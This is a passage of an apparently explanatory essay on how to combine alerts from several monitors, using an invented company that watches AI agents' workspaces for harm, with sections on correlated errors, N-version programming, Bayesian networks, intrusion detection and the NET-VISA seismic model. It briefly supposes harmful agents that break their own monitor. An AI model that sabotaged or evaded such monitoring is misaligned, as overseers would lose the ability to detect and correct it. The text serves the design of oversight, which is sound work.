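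The probabilities in such networks are often expert estimates. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Network Models in Cyber Security*, reviewed 17 networks, of which 11 took their probabilities entirely from expert judgement. Pecchia and colleagues' network was one of only three that took both structure and probabilities from data. It was fairly small, with fewer than 40 variables.

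It removed about 80% of the false positives, meaning users whom the monitoring wrongly treated as compromised. *Big Data in Critical Infrastructures Security Monitoring* (Aniello, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2014), a later paper that Pecchia co-wrote, adds that it did so without missing any compromised user. If the hit rate stays the same and the false-alarm rate falls to a fifth, the likelihood ratio becomes five times as large. Monitor A's ratio would rise from 16 to 80, and the precision of its alerts from 1.6% to 7.4%. That is a substantial gain, but it may not be enough where harm is rare.

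The claim of no misses is harder to carry over to other settings. Its strength depends on how many compromised users the data contained. If there were 20, for example, finding all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

The same event can be ordinary for one account holder and strange for another, so a login from abroad means little for someone who travels every week. *An Expectation Maximization Approach to Detecting Compromised Remote Access Accounts* (Gold, Priest and Carter, 2013) addresses this by building a naive Bayes model for each user from the features of that user's remote sessions. The system compares how probable a new session is under the user's model and under a model of an attacker. It updates both models as sessions arrive, giving each session more influence on the model that fits it better. The attacker model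 can therefore improve without a large collection of labelled attacks, although training a system on its own guesses can also reinforce its mistakes.

At NCSA, Cao and colleagues later tested a different method, which takes the order of events into account. They wrote its rules using incidents from 2008 and 2009 and tested it on incidents from 2010 to 2013. It flagged 46 of 62 malicious users and 19 of 1,253 users recorded as benign, a likelihood ratio of about 49. The centre then confirmed that six of those 19 had behaved maliciously, so the original labels made the method look somewhat worse than it was. The source of the test data biased the results in the method's favour. Raw logs existed for only five of the 65 test incidents. For the others, the researchers took the events from reports that analysts had written afterwards, when they already knew that an attack had happened and which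 events mattered.

Seven of the 16 malicious users the method missed had left only one or two recorded events. No rule for combining evidence can help much when there is so little of it. Even in the invented company, where the monitors are fairly strong, alerts from A and B alone put the probability of harm at only 24.3%.

### Good rankings and extreme probabilities

Naive Bayes can rank cases correctly while giving probabilities that are badly wrong. If the company had only monitor A and two exact copies of it, all three would fire together, and the rule would count one alert three times, just like a system that counts repeated alerts separately. It would report an 80% probability of harm when the true figure is still 1.6%. When A is silent, the rule would count the silence three times and report a probability about 20 times too low. The repeated evidence makes the probabilities too extreme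 in both directions, but the workspaces that A flags still rank above those it doesn't.

Probabilities that are too extreme matter little if a person only wants to know which of two hypotheses is more likely, since reporting 99% when the truth is 70% gives the same answer. They matter much more for rare harms, because the true probability is usually far below one half and overcounting can push the estimate above it, as in the example with the copies. A company that sends the top 20 cases to reviewers each day can use inflated probabilities, provided the order is right. But if it suspends any agent above 80%, it needs to correct for the dependence between monitors.

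Nor is the order always safe. It survived in the example because the company had counted all of its evidence three times. If the company keeps monitors A, B and C and adds one copy of A, only A's evidence counts twice. The rule then gives these results for two workspaces:

| Monitors that fire | Reported probability of harm | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 5.1% | 0.34% |
| B and C | 2.2% | 9.5% |

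A reviewer with time for only one of them would open the wrong workspace.

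## What happens when alerts are not independent

Even a strong correlation between monitors isn't a problem if it arises only because they all respond to harm. Suppose half of the company's workspaces were harmful, while monitors A and B still fired at the same rates on harmful and harmless workspaces and stayed conditionally independent. B would fire on 32% of all workspaces but on 57% of those that A flags, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would still give the right answer.

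Multiplying can fail when alerts are related for some other reason. The exact copies of monitor A were an extreme case, and more often one alert repeats only part of another's evidence.

### The example with shared errors

Suppose the company checks its past alerts and finds that A and B make many of the same mistakes. Each has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before. But once A has fired, B fires with a probability of 0.7 in harmful workspaces and 0.5 in harmless ones, instead of 0.6 and 0.03. Perhaps some harmless workspaces contain security training material that sets off both monitors.

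The likelihood ratio for B's alert now has to take A's alert into account:

P(B fires | A fired, harmful) / P(B fires | A fired, harmless) = 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4

If C is still independent of both, the three alerts have a combined ratio of 16 × 1.4 × 25 = 560, not 8,000. The probability of harm is 35.9%, not 88.9%. The other patterns change too:

| Monitors that fire | Harmful workspaces | Harmless workspaces | Probability of harm | Probability if independent |
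|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.8 | 5.0 | 35.9% | 88.9% |
| A and C | 1.2 | 5.0 | 19.4% | 14.2% |
| B and C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7% | 9.5% |
| A and B | 2.8 | 245 | 1.1% | 14.0% |

A reviewer who opens every workspace with at least two alerts still finds 7 of the 10 harmful ones, but opens about 263 workspaces instead of 37. Nearly all of the extra workspaces are ones that only A and B flag. An alert from B without one from A is now stronger evidence of harm, with a ratio of 38 instead of 20, because B now seldom flags a harmless workspace that A does not.

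The order of the alerts doesn't change the combined ratio. If the reviewer starts with B, B's alert has the full ratio of 20 and A's alert then has a ratio of only 1.12, so the product is still 22.4.

To tell whether multiplying is safe, the company has to check harmful and harmless workspaces separately, because the overall overlap between two monitors is not enough. Here B fires on 50% of the workspaces that A flags. In the half-harmful company it fired on 57%, and multiplying was exact. Where harm is rare, the company can do a rough check on all workspaces together, because almost all of them are harmless. It would find about 255 workspaces with alerts from both A and B, while independence predicts about 20.

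### When agreement is worth more

Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose B depends on A only in harmful workspaces, perhaps because large thefts of data set off both monitors and small ones set off neither. Once A has fired, B fires with a probability of 0.7 in harmful workspaces and 0.03 in harmless ones. B's likelihood ratio therefore rises from 20 to 23.3, and the probability of harm after three alerts is 90.3%. Reducing the weight of B's alert because the two monitors are correlated would lower the estimate when it should rise.

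In this version, an alert from B alone is weaker evidence of harm than before. When A does not fire, B fires on 20% of harmful workspaces and 3% of harmless ones, a ratio of 6.7.

The two conditional probabilities can also rise together. If A's alert made B's alert 1.2 times as likely in both groups, the probabilities would be 0.72 and 0.036, and their ratio would still be 20. The weight of B's alert as evidence depends only on this ratio, so a company needs to know how the monitors behave together in both groups.

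### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Monitors built by separate teams might seem likely to make different mistakes. N-version programming relied on a similar idea, in which several people or teams each write a version of the same program, every version runs on each input, and the majority answer is used. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

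Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

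Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The 28th program supplied the right answer for every input, so the failures were still dependent once the truth was known.

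Copying between students is unlikely to explain the common faults, because all those found in a preliminary analysis involved both universities. Some students made the same mathematical mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

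Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph disputed the result, objecting that the programs were small and poorly tested and that the students who wrote them had followed no rigorous development method. They also pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

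Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, not failures on the same input. The two counts can differ a great deal. In their own experiment, many of the coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities and Kelly among the researchers, which again found that failures were not independent.

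The reply gives one side's account, but it is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics' better point was that a different development method might produce fewer shared failures, but neither side had a controlled comparison of methods. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later described fault correlation as a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

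In their reply, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for single versions and 40 per million for groups of three. Based on the individual failure counts, the rate for groups would have been about 1 per million if the versions had failed independently. Voting therefore helped a lot, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was useless, but the groups failed almost forty times as often as they would have with independent failures.

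*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 48 acceptable versions written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions had computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs also improved reliability, but achieved only 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed.

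The rarer joint failures should be, the harder it is to confirm independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The invented company has a smaller version of this problem. If its monitors were independent, all three should fire on about 0.3 harmless workspaces. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the company would find no such workspaces about 5% of the time. At that higher rate, three alerts would mean a 44% probability of harm instead of the 88.9% calculated under independence.

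### The effective number of alerts

A common summary of dependence is the effective number of alerts,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of alerts and ρ is the average correlation between pairs. With 20 alerts and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 20 / 6.7, or about 3.

The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. It describes averages. If n measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

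As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, no number of alerts is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent ones, and going from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that classified pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

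Twenty independent alerts with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by about a million and raise a prior probability of 0.1% to 99.9%. Three such alerts would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the same prior to 0.8%.

This kind of discount is exact when n monitors produce scores that follow bell curves of equal width, harm raises every score by the same amount, and every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ among both harmful and harmless workspaces. The correct total is then the sum of the log likelihood ratios divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Real monitors seldom meet all these conditions.

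The formula also needs the correlation that remains once the truth is known. In the half-harmful company, the ordinary correlation between A and B is 0.47, but their ratios need no discount. Using 0.47 in the formula would wrongly discount the ratios because the monitors are right at the same time.

Yes-or-no alerts are a further problem, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Imagine 20 monitors with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as A. In 30% of workspaces, a shared component makes them all give the same answer, and in the rest they are independent. Every pair has a correlation of 0.3, so the formula gives about 3 effective alerts, or a ratio of about 3,900. But when all 20 fire on a harmless workspace, the shared component is almost always the reason. The true ratio is

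(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8²⁰) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05²⁰) ≈ 16.5

so the 20 alerts are worth about as much as one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies an effective number of 3.51 to unanimous votes by ten language models, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives it from their average correlation, but an average correlation cannot settle what a unanimous vote is worth.

The effective number also depends on its purpose. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 language models with human raters. On one dataset, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 humans when they measured how closely its votes matched the spread of human answers, and to 4.2 when they measured how varied its errors were. An effective number is useful as a warning that 20 alerts may contain little evidence, or that a twenty-first monitor would add little, but it is a poor substitute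 for the likelihood ratio of a particular set of alerts.

### Ways to correct the sum

A joint probability table lists every possible pattern of alerts, with its probability under each hypothesis. It needs no assumption about how the monitors are related, but it needs a lot of data. Three monitors can produce eight patterns, and 20 monitors can produce more than a million. A pattern that has never occurred in a harmless workspace would get an infinite likelihood ratio, unless the analyst adjusts the counts. Even with three monitors, the company has only ten harmful workspaces from which to estimate the probabilities of eight patterns.

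Conditional ratios, such as the 1.4 for B after A, need less data than the full table. The company has to know only how often B fires on workspaces that A has flagged. Only 8 of those are harmful, so the estimate for harmful workspaces will be rough. If B fired on 5 of the 8, its ratio would be 1.25, and if it fired on 7, it would be 1.75. Both are much closer to the true ratio than 20 is. Most of the correction comes from the harmless workspaces, and A has flagged about 500 of those, so that estimate will be more reliable. The difficulty grows with the number of monitors, because a fourth may depend on the first three in combination. Accounting for every combination would again require the full table.

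Another option is to merge monitors that make similar errors and measure the rates of the merged monitor. A merged monitor that fires when either A or B does has a hit rate of 0.84, a false-alarm rate of 0.055 and a ratio of 15.3. Together with an alert from C, an alert from this monitor gives a 27.6% probability of harm. The company no longer has to model the overlap between A and B, but it can't tell whether one or both of them fired. It also has to choose the right monitors to merge, and a common origin is only a partial guide. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of language models and prompts as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so merging by family would have left much of the dependence in place.

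Shrinking the summed evidence takes the least work. The company adds up the logarithms of the ratios as before, divides the total by a number greater than one, and then adds the log prior odds, which it leaves unchanged. The divisor can come from the effective-number formula or from past cases. A single divisor treats all pairs of monitors alike, however, and in the example only A and B overlap. Their correlation among harmless workspaces is 0.63, so the average over the three pairs is 0.21. The results for three sets of alerts, without counting silence, are:

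| Alerts | Multiplied ratio | Shrunk ratio | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 8,000 | 557 | 560 |
| A and C | 400 | 141 | 400 |
| A and B | 320 | 117 | 22.4 |

The figure for all three alerts is almost right, but only by chance. The other two sets of alerts get nearly equal figures, although one is about 18 times stronger than the other. A more flexible method is to give each monitor its own weight, which logistic regression can learn from labelled cases. But unless the analyst adds a term for A and B together, B's weight is the same whether or not A has also raised an alert.

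Tree-structured models are a compromise between full independence and the joint table. Each monitor may depend on the hypothesis and on at most one other monitor. Software measures how strongly each pair is related within the harmful and harmless groups, then keeps the strongest links that do not form a loop. For 20 monitors, the model needs 39 probabilities per hypothesis, compared with 20 under independence. In the example, a single link from A to B gives exactly 35.9%. A tree works less well when one thing sets off many monitors, because it can represent only some of the links between them. A model that includes the common cause as a variable may then fit better.

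When monitors report scores, an analyst can use a copula, a function that joins separate score distributions into one joint distribution, to model each monitor first and their dependence afterwards. The analyst must choose the copula's shape, which matters most for extreme scores, where data are scarce and alerts occur. Under the common Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve, if two monitors have a correlation of 0.5 and one's score is in its top 1%, the other's is too about 13% of the time. For the top 0.01%, that falls to about 2%. If training material gives two monitors their highest scores together, an analyst using this copula will greatly underestimate how often both raise false alarms at once.

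Replacing Bayes' rule with Dempster's rule does not avoid the problem. Dempster's rule lets an analyst leave part of the belief uncommitted, so an alert might get a weight of 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "don't know". Two such alerts leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 uncommitted, and belief in harm rises to 0.84. This calculation is valid only if the sources are independent, but the rule would give the same 0.84 if the second alert were an exact copy of the first.

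None of these corrections recovers evidence the monitors never collected. Kohli tried established methods for combining votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved.

A company with no data on how its monitors overlap can plan for the worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies decisions in which each source is well understood but the correlation between sources is unknown. It shows that with two possible states and two possible actions, relying on one source and ignoring the rest gives the best guaranteed result. A company following this strategy that could only suspend an agent or leave it alone would base that choice on one monitor. This is very cautious, since an alert from C alone means a 2.4%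 probability of harm. With more actions available, such as sending a workspace to a reviewer first, the best guaranteed strategy may use several monitors.

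## Bayesian networks and other models of what caused the alerts

An analyst can discount overlapping alerts without knowing why they overlap, but a reviewer who knows the reason can often check it. If monitors A and B in the invented company both fire on security training material, the reviewer can look for that material in the workspace. A Bayesian network represents the presence of that material as a separate variable.

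### Nodes, arrows and probability tables

A *node* in a Bayesian network is a variable, such as "the workspace is harmful" or "monitor A fired". An *arrow* runs from a cause to something it directly affects, and the arrows can't form a loop. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows leading into it. Each node has a *probability table*, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. For a node without parents, the table is a prior probability.

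The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

To find the probability of harm given certain alerts, software adds up the products for all combinations that include those alerts. The probability is the share of that total that comes from combinations in which the workspace is harmful.

In the naive Bayes version of the example, arrows run from "harmful" to each of the three monitors and nowhere else. To represent the overlap between A and B, the analyst adds a node for training material, with arrows to both monitors. Suppose that 3% of workspaces contain such material, whether they are harmful or not. The monitors fire on harmless workspaces with these probabilities:

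| Harmless workspaces | A fires | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| With training material | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without training material | 0.024 | 0.0024 |

Within each row, A and B are independent. Across all harmless workspaces combined, the table gives the same firing rates and overlap as the earlier example, without using a correlation figure.

The new node also shows what a reviewer could learn by opening the workspace. Ignoring C, the probability of harm is 2.2% when A and B both fire. Suppose that both fire on 56% of harmful workspaces, as before, whether or not those workspaces contain training material. The probability of harm then rises to 91% if the reviewer finds no training material and falls to about 0.1%, roughly its level before the alerts, if the reviewer finds some.

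The alerts alone do not determine the figures in the table. A different share of workspaces with training material, combined with different firing rates, would produce the same overlap. The company has to open a sample of workspaces to find out how common the material is.

### Several causes of one burst of alerts

A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 1,024 rows, and nobody has data for most of them. The *noisy-OR rule* fills in such a table from a few numbers. It assumes that each cause that is present has its own separate chance of producing the effect, so the effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it:

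P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each of the causes present would produce the effect by itself. The *leak* is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. With ten possible causes, the rule needs eleven numbers.

Suppose that a monitor raises a sudden burst of alerts about one agent. On any given day, the agent is behaving harmfully with probability 0.001, and harmful behaviour produces a burst with probability 0.8. A faulty update to the monitor has a prior probability of 0.02 and produces a burst with probability 0.9. With neither cause, the probability of a burst is 0.001. In a million agent-days, one would expect:

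| Situation | Agent-days | Probability of a burst | Bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour only | 980 | 0.800 | 784 |
| Faulty update only | 19,980 | 0.900 | 17,984 |
| Both | 20 | 0.980 | 20 |
| Neither | 979,020 | 0.001 | 979 |

Harmful behaviour is present in 804 of the 19,767 bursts, so its probability after a burst is 4.1%. The probability of a faulty update is 91%.

An engineer then tests the monitor. If it proves sound, only the bursts in the first and last rows remain possible, and the probability of harmful behaviour rises to 784 / 1,763, or 44.5%. If the monitor proves faulty, the probability falls to 20 / 18,004, or 0.1%.

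Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Harmful behaviour and faulty updates are independent causes, but once their shared effect, the burst, is known to have happened, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. The reverse happens with two alerts that have a common cause, which are related until that cause is known and independent afterwards.

Finding a fault in the monitor makes the burst nearly worthless as evidence, because a faulty monitor would probably have produced one anyway. The probability of harm returns to about its base rate, so the fault doesn't show that the agent is harmless. This assumes that the agent can't cause the fault. If harmful agents broke the monitor half the time, the network would need an arrow from "harmful behaviour" to "faulty monitor", and finding a fault would leave the probability of harm at 2.7%.

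Noisy-OR is also the wrong rule when causes interact. A stolen password may be useful only if the server accepts outside connections, and some faulty updates silence a monitor instead of setting it off. In these cases, the analyst has to fill in the affected rows of the table separately.

### Adding the monitor's reliability

In *Handling IDS' Reliability in Alert Correlation* (2010), Tabia and Leray proposed a network that separates suspicious activity from the alerts that report it. For each type of alert, one node represents what really happened, which nobody observes directly, and its child node represents the alert. A probability table linking the two nodes records how reliable that type of alert has been in the past.

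They tested the network on alerts from Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, on a university campus. The task was to predict nine kinds of severe attack on web servers from the less serious alerts that came before. They trained the network on one month of alerts from 2007 and tested it on the next:

| Network | Severe attacks predicted | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
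| Without reliability nodes | 76.9% | 1.58% | 29 |
| With reliability nodes | 73.9% | 0.74% | 13 |

The likelihood ratio of a prediction therefore doubled, from about 49 to about 100. Tabia and Leray achieved this by assessing the reliability of only three types of alert, which accounted for most of Snort's false alarms. A company with a few very noisy monitors might gain a lot by assessing the reliability of those first.

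One weakness of the result is that the labels also came from Snort. The software labelled a period as containing a severe attack if Snort had raised one of nine high-severity alerts, so the network learned to predict later alerts, which may have been false. Tabia and Leray also could not measure missed attacks because they did not have the original network traffic.

They also let the network give no answer when the probabilities of "attack" and "no attack" were close. Requiring a gap of one third lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.74% to 0.65%, but it also lowered the share of attacks predicted from 73.9% to 65.2%. That seems a poor trade-off compared with what the reliability nodes achieved.

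A separate reliability node for each alert type cannot represent a fault that affects several types at once. If one bad update makes five alert types unreliable, the network needs a single node for the update, with arrows to all five.

### Adding evidence about the system

In 2004, Zhai, Ning and colleagues at North Carolina State University published *Reasoning about Complementary Intrusion Evidence*, which combines alerts that something may have happened with scans and file checks that show what has changed. Like the method of Ning, Cui and Reeves, their software uses the prerequisites and consequences of attacks. It draws arrows from the prerequisites to the alert and from the alert to the consequences.

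In their example, an alert reports an attack on a server's login service. The alert has a 60% chance of being real if the service is running and vulnerable, and no chance otherwise. A successful attack stops the service, so if a scan later finds that the service has stopped, the alert is more likely to have been real.

The probability rises to 100% under the example's tables because the network includes no other reason for the service to stop, such as an administrator stopping it. With a 5% chance of some other reason, the probability would be 97%. This small difference matters because later evidence can never overturn an alert at 100%.

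Zhai and colleagues staged five attacks on a network of three PCs and added recorded background traffic that set off 325 false alerts. The average probability of alerts about successful attacks was 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the other alerts before the calculation, and 14 to 28 times afterwards. In the attack they describe most fully, the probability of the alert about the initial break-in rose from 30% to 100%, and the probabilities of 169 false alerts fell from 25% to zero.

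The other 156 false alerts in that attack were all of one type, and they show how a network can go wrong. A table with 156 parents would have 2¹⁵⁶ entries, so the software merged the alerts into one node that means "at least one of these was a successful attack". It calculated the new node's prior with

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅₆)

which has the same form as noisy-OR. The formula treats repeated alerts as independent chances of a real attack, when they very likely shared one harmless cause. The probability rose from 7.5% for each alert to 50% for the group. It probably stopped at 50% only because the software assigns that probability to any system condition that nobody has checked.

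The network can also help find attacks that the intrusion detector missed. When a scan finds a change that no alert accounts for, the software adds a hypothetical attack that would have caused it. It added ten in the five tests. Six matched successful attacks that the detector had missed, and a seventh matched a real attempt that had failed.

This evidence comes from attacks staged in a laboratory, which left traces that the scanning tools could find. The method assigns lower probabilities to alerts about failed attempts, even though a company may want to know about those. It also can't assess attacks that leave the system unchanged, such as scans that only gather information. An AI agent that reads confidential files and remembers their contents would pose a similar problem.

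### Adding duration and order

None of these networks can directly represent how long a condition lasted or which alert came first. A dynamic Bayesian network does this by copying the network for each time step, but it quickly becomes large. *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Kulkarni and Schumann, 2025) describes a design that keeps the network small by handling time in a separate program.

The program checks rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the battery voltage has been below 12 volts for a minute". It passes the results to a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each fault. These probabilities go back to the program, so a rule can refer to an earlier diagnosis. Rules about the future can have the value "maybe". If a drone must reach 300 feet within 20 seconds, the value is "maybe" until the drone reaches that height or the time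 runs out.

Kulkarni and Schumann demonstrated the design on a simulated drone motor with its battery and controller. A worn bearing and a damaged winding both raise the motor's current and then its temperature, so the network eventually gives both faults a high probability. A temporal rule picks the fault whose probability became high first. The program needs only a small buffer to follow a signal over 90 time steps, while a dynamic network would need 90 copies.

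The demonstration consists of a few simulated runs and includes no error rates. The rules and most of the network's structure come from engineering documents that list how each part of a drone can fail. No such list exists for an AI agent, so a company would have to write its own rules. One rule might be that an outside connection matters more if it comes within ten minutes of the agent reading a password file.

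### A network as a monitor

A Bayesian network can also serve as a monitor of an AI system. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, propose a network that describes which outputs are acceptable for which inputs in a particular setting. In their example, a hospital uses an AI system to support treatment decisions, and experts build a network from the hospital's own protocols. The monitor needs only the AI system's inputs and outputs, and it compares them with the network using

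conflict = log [P(output) × P(inputs) / P(output and inputs)]

All the probabilities come from the experts' network, given what is known about the setting. The formula modifies an older measure that also counts conflict among the inputs. Onnes and colleagues remove that part because such conflict can come from an unusual patient rather than from the AI system.

The result is positive when the inputs make the output less probable. If the network gives a treatment a probability of 0.30 in general but 0.03 for patients with certain symptoms, the conflict is log 10, which is 1 in base 10. Zero is the natural threshold, but it would raise an alert when a treatment's probability fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and not when it rose from 0.001 to 0.002, however unsuitable the treatment was.

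Onnes and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs more study. They illustrate the idea with a four-variable network but have not evaluated it in practice, which would require a tested network of norms. The idea's hit rate and false-alarm rate are therefore unknown.

### Inferring events and grouping alerts together

Most of these networks take the grouping of alerts as given, so an alert placed in the wrong case distorts every probability calculated from it. Qin and Lee's *Discovering Novel Attack Strategies from INFOSEC Alerts* also treats the link between two alerts as uncertain. Its network has one parent node, which represents how strongly the two alerts are linked, and nine child nodes, which represent kinds of consequence, such as full control of a machine or an information leak. Each child node records whether the earlier attack could have provided something that the later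 one needs. The network then calculates the probability that the alerts belong together.

Scoring alerts in pairs can give inconsistent results. For example, alert 1 may seem linked to alert 2, and alert 2 to alert 3, while alerts 1 and 3 seem unrelated. A list of pairs also doesn't show how many separate incidents took place.

A joint model compares complete explanations of the alerts, each stating how many events occurred, which alerts each event caused and which alerts were false. This is difficult because there are so many possible explanations. If 20 alerts can each belong to one of two events or be false, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign them, and allowing a third event adds more.

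### NET-VISA and the nuclear test ban

The most thoroughly tested model of this kind monitors earthquakes and explosions. The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors that includes about 120 seismic stations. Software at each station reports a detection when the ground suddenly moves more than it has recently. These detections correspond to alerts, and up to 90% of them are false. They go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which turns them into a bulletin listing each event's time, place and magnitude.

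The centre's older software groups detections by rules of thumb and then finds the location that best fits each group. It missed nearly a third of the events of interest, and about half of the events it reported were not real, so a large team of analysts corrected its bulletin. In 2013, Arora, Russell and Sudderth described a Bayesian replacement in *NET-VISA*. In *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Arora calls the replacement an open-universe model, a term for models that don't fix in advance how many things exist.

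The model's prior assumes that events occur at an average rate of 4.6 an hour and become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Most of the prior probability for location follows the map of past events, but 0.1% is spread evenly over the whole Earth. Without that share, an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes would have almost no prior probability, and such explosions are what the treaty organisation most needs to find.

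The model also estimates the chance that a station detects each of 14 types of wave that an event sends out, based on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. For each detection, it gives the probability of the measured time, direction and strength. For stations with little data, the model bases its estimates partly on the average of the other stations.

Finally, the model describes false detections. Some are random noise, which occurs at a different rate at each station. Up to half of all detections are repeats, which happen because a wave fades unevenly and its later peaks can set off the software again. Since the measurements of a repeat resemble those of the original detection, a model that treated repeats as random noise would infer extra events to explain them.

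With these parts, the software can score any proposed event. The score compares an explanation that includes the event with one in which its detections are all noise or repeats:

score = prior for the event × one factor for each station and wave type

If the station detected the wave, the factor is the probability of that detection given the event, divided by the probability that it would arise as noise or a repeat. If the station did not detect the wave, the factor is the probability of a miss. This is the usual product of prior odds and likelihood ratios, with missed detections included as evidence.

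In an invented example, an event has a prior of 1 in 10,000, and three stations each listen for one type of wave. Two of them report detections with factors of 200 each. The third detects 90% of such events but reports nothing, so its factor is 0.1. The score is 0.0001 × 200 × 200 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the software rejects the event. If the third station were far away and detected only 30% of such events, its factor would be 0.7 and the score 2.8, so the software would keep the event. The older software ignored silent stations.

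It would take far too long to score every possible explanation, so the program improves a single explanation step by step:

1. Treat every new detection as noise or a repeat.
2. Use the direction and angle of each detected wave to estimate where it came from, and propose events near those places.
3. Assign each detection to the event and wave type that fit it best, or leave it as noise or a repeat if that is more probable.
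4. Try 100 random changes to each event's time, place, depth and magnitude, and keep the best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then delete any event with a score below 1.
6. Move forward 15 minutes and start again with the new detections.

The search can reassign detections whenever it moves an event, and it can move an event whenever its detections change. A system that forms its cases first cannot make these corrections. But the search may settle on a good explanation and miss a better one, and it returns only one explanation, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Two locations fitted one event well, for example, and the program chose one about two degrees from the analysts' choice.

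### How well NET-VISA works

Arora and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from two and a half months of data and tested it on seven other days, using the analysts' final list of 832 events as the truth. NET-VISA found 88.5% of them, compared with 69.7% for the older software at the same precision, so it missed roughly 60% fewer events. The two had almost the same average location error.

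The gain was largest where evidence was scarce. NET-VISA found 77% of the events whose detecting stations were all on one side, and the older software found 49%. Both found every event that was surrounded by stations. NET-VISA did slightly worse on very deep events, probably because its prior gives all depths equal probability, but there were few of these events.

The comparison was not quite even, because NET-VISA could use a set of auxiliary stations to propose events, while the older software could use them only to support events it had already found. But the analysts' list also lacked some real events, so some of NET-VISA's correct events were counted as false. Arora and colleagues checked this with a bulletin for the continental United States, which draws on many more stations. NET-VISA found 14.4% of the bulletin's 132 events, and the analysts had found 3%.

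The data centre also ran its own evaluation, running NET-VISA on live data alongside the older software for three months. The results were broadly similar. The centre then tested it on the aftershocks of the March 2011 Tohoku earthquake. NET-VISA matched 15% more of the reviewed events than the older software did, and 98.4% of the events it reported were in the reviewed bulletin.

NET-VISA is now in operational use at the data centre. Analysts use it, along with other tools, to review and improve the standard automatic bulletin, so they still make the final judgement.

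### What detailed models cost

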